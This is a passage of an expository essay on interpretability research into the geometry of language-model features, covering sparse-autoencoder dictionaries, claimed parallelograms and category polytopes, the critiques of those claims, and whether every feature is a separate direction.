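In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structure in how the entries are arranged. They searched for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, where the step from "man" to "woman" should match the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search among dictionary entries found mostly noise, so they turned to Gemma 2 2B's own early activations. There, irrelevant differences such as word length distorted the shapes. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna"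 or "Bern".

The parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers used linear discriminant analysis to remove these differences. This method looks for directions along which members of each labelled group lie close together and the groups lie far apart. Such directions can exist even for randomly chosen groups, so the result needs to be checked on new word pairs. Even if the parallelograms hold up, they would show that relations are consistent, but not that concepts are separate.

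Li and colleagues also asked whether entries that fire in the same documents point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 entries fired in the same 256-token blocks. They grouped the entries by how often they fired together, then again by direction alone, and compared the results. When they divided the entries into two groups, one contained mostly entries for code and mathematics and the other mostly entries for English prose.

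The agreement between the two methods was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted an entry's group from its direction was also 74 standard deviations more accurate than one given random directions. Those figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how separate the groups are. If entries were spread evenly along a line from code to prose, and each fired mostly with its neighbours, both methods would split the line near the middle and agree very well.

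The link between firing and direction also seems weaker at a fine scale. Bhalla and colleagues took nine dictionary entries, three each for colours, days and temperature, and could recover the three groups from the entries' firing patterns but not from the similarity of their directions.

Li and colleagues report that the cloud of dictionary entries as a whole varies more in some directions than in others, with variance falling off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. A single Gaussian cloud can have the same pattern, so this isn't evidence for clusters.

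### Do categories form polytopes?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about the shape of categories. They studied the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score each of its 256,000 possible next tokens, rather than entries from a sparse autoencoder. They centred these vectors and rescaled them to have the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. Then, for a category such as "mammal", they looked for a vector onto which all mammal words have about the same projection and other words have one near zero.

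In their account, a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope, a solid shape with one category vector at each corner. They also argue that making a text more likely to be about animals should not change the odds of mammals against birds. From this they prove that

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

so a narrower category adds something perpendicular to the broader one. They found this pattern across hundreds of categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

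Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same shapes appear where they should not. They made five categories out of unrelated objects and got the same polytopes and right angles. Animal categories formed polytopes even when the token vectors came from an untrained model. The vectors for "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

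Four vectors in a space with 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane, and any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. We therefore learn nothing about the categories from finding such a polytope.

Averaging can produce the right angles if the word vectors are close to perpendicular. Suppose they are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If "animal" has N words, its vector has a squared length of 1/N. Its dot product with the average of any subset of those words is also 1/N, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. Real word vectors can't all be perpendicular, because there are far more tokens than dimensions, but two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

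Park and colleagues' published version includes controls that bear on this objection, although it does not cite the critique. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained, much as the averaging argument predicts. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a narrow category's sample was no longer contained in the broad one's. The real categories stayed nearly perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2. That is close to the −0.24 that the averaging argument predicts by chance for a subset with half the words. The right angles therefore do seem to reflect meaning, but these controls don't show that the polytopes do.

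The paper also has evidence closer to a test for clusters. Along the direction from "plant" to "animal", the figures imply that the two groups of words are about six standard deviations apart, easily enough for two peaks. But the figures include the words used to determine the direction, and after whitening, even two random groups of 50 words would have averages about nine standard deviations apart along the line between them. The results for held-out words are more convincing. On average, held-out members of a category projected close to the predicted value, and random words projected close to zero. To find out whether there are separate peaks, we would also need to know how many held-out words fall in between.

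An untrained model would also be a useful control for sparse autoencoders. Activations for the same word would probably form groups even without training, so a dictionary entry that fires on one word doesn't prove that training created a separate concept.

### Is every feature a separate direction?

The DeepMind essay separates two versions of the idea behind feature dictionaries. In the weak version, networks represent many features as directions. Its author considers this version well supported and, in the discussion, cites single directions that reliably control a model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request. In the strong version, all or nearly all features are directions. The "strong feature hypothesis" adds that each direction has one meaning that people can understand on its own. If this were true, a complete enough list of features would fully describe a model, and researchers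 could check its safety by going through the list.

The essay gives several reasons for doubt. It is unclear which concepts count as simple, since "dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds. Some variables may matter only inside a computation, like the counter in a program's loop, and not correspond to anything in the input. A system's behavior can also reflect knowledge that isn't stored as a feature. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible games, in which case the reasons for the choice are not stored in any one place.

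Bhalla and colleagues propose a middle position, at least as a working model, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each representing one concept. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the usual view of features as directions. Otherwise, concepts such as colour and temperature can still be separate, while the values within each one vary continuously. Someone could therefore deny that every feature is a direction and still believe that the set of concepts is discrete.

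The failures of sparse autoencoders do not settle the dispute. Absorption occurred even in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, where every feature was a separate direction, so a defender of the strong hypothesis can attribute messy dictionaries to the training penalty. A tidy list of features would not prove the hypothesis either, because an autoencoder would also produce one for a circular representation.

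Convergence would be better evidence. The essay suggests that if there were one true set of features, large or well-tuned dictionaries should settle on it, perhaps with a visible change in performance at the right size. As of 2024, its author knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. Chanin and colleagues' recovery of four independent features is a partial exception, but they had given the dictionary exactly four entries.

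### Looking below the threshold

A dictionary can still help researchers find out whether a feature is binary or graded, provided they also look at the values before the threshold. They could project the network's original activations onto an entry's direction and check whether intermediate values are rare. Absorbed cases would then show up as inputs that project clearly onto the direction but don't make the entry fire.

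Interference can hide the fact that a feature is either on or off in such a plot. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of inputs, always with strength 1, and interference from other features adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The "on" group is 3.3 standard deviations from the "off" group, less than the 4.1 needed for a group this rare to form its own peak. The threshold removes much of that noise, but it can also create a gap where there was none.

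Training the same kind of autoencoder on a Gaussian surrogate of the real activations can help tell these cases apart. If the autoencoder reconstructs the real activations just as accurately with fewer active entries, they have structure that a Gaussian lacks. Features that are usually off would naturally explain this, but like the dog's head in Bau's example, they need not form separate peaks.

Researchers could test for peaks by taking the entries that tile one concept and counting how often new inputs fall near a border, where two entries match about equally well. On the evenly filled circle with 12 entries, a third of the inputs lie within 5° of a border. If the activations formed tight clusters with one entry at the centre of each, almost none would.
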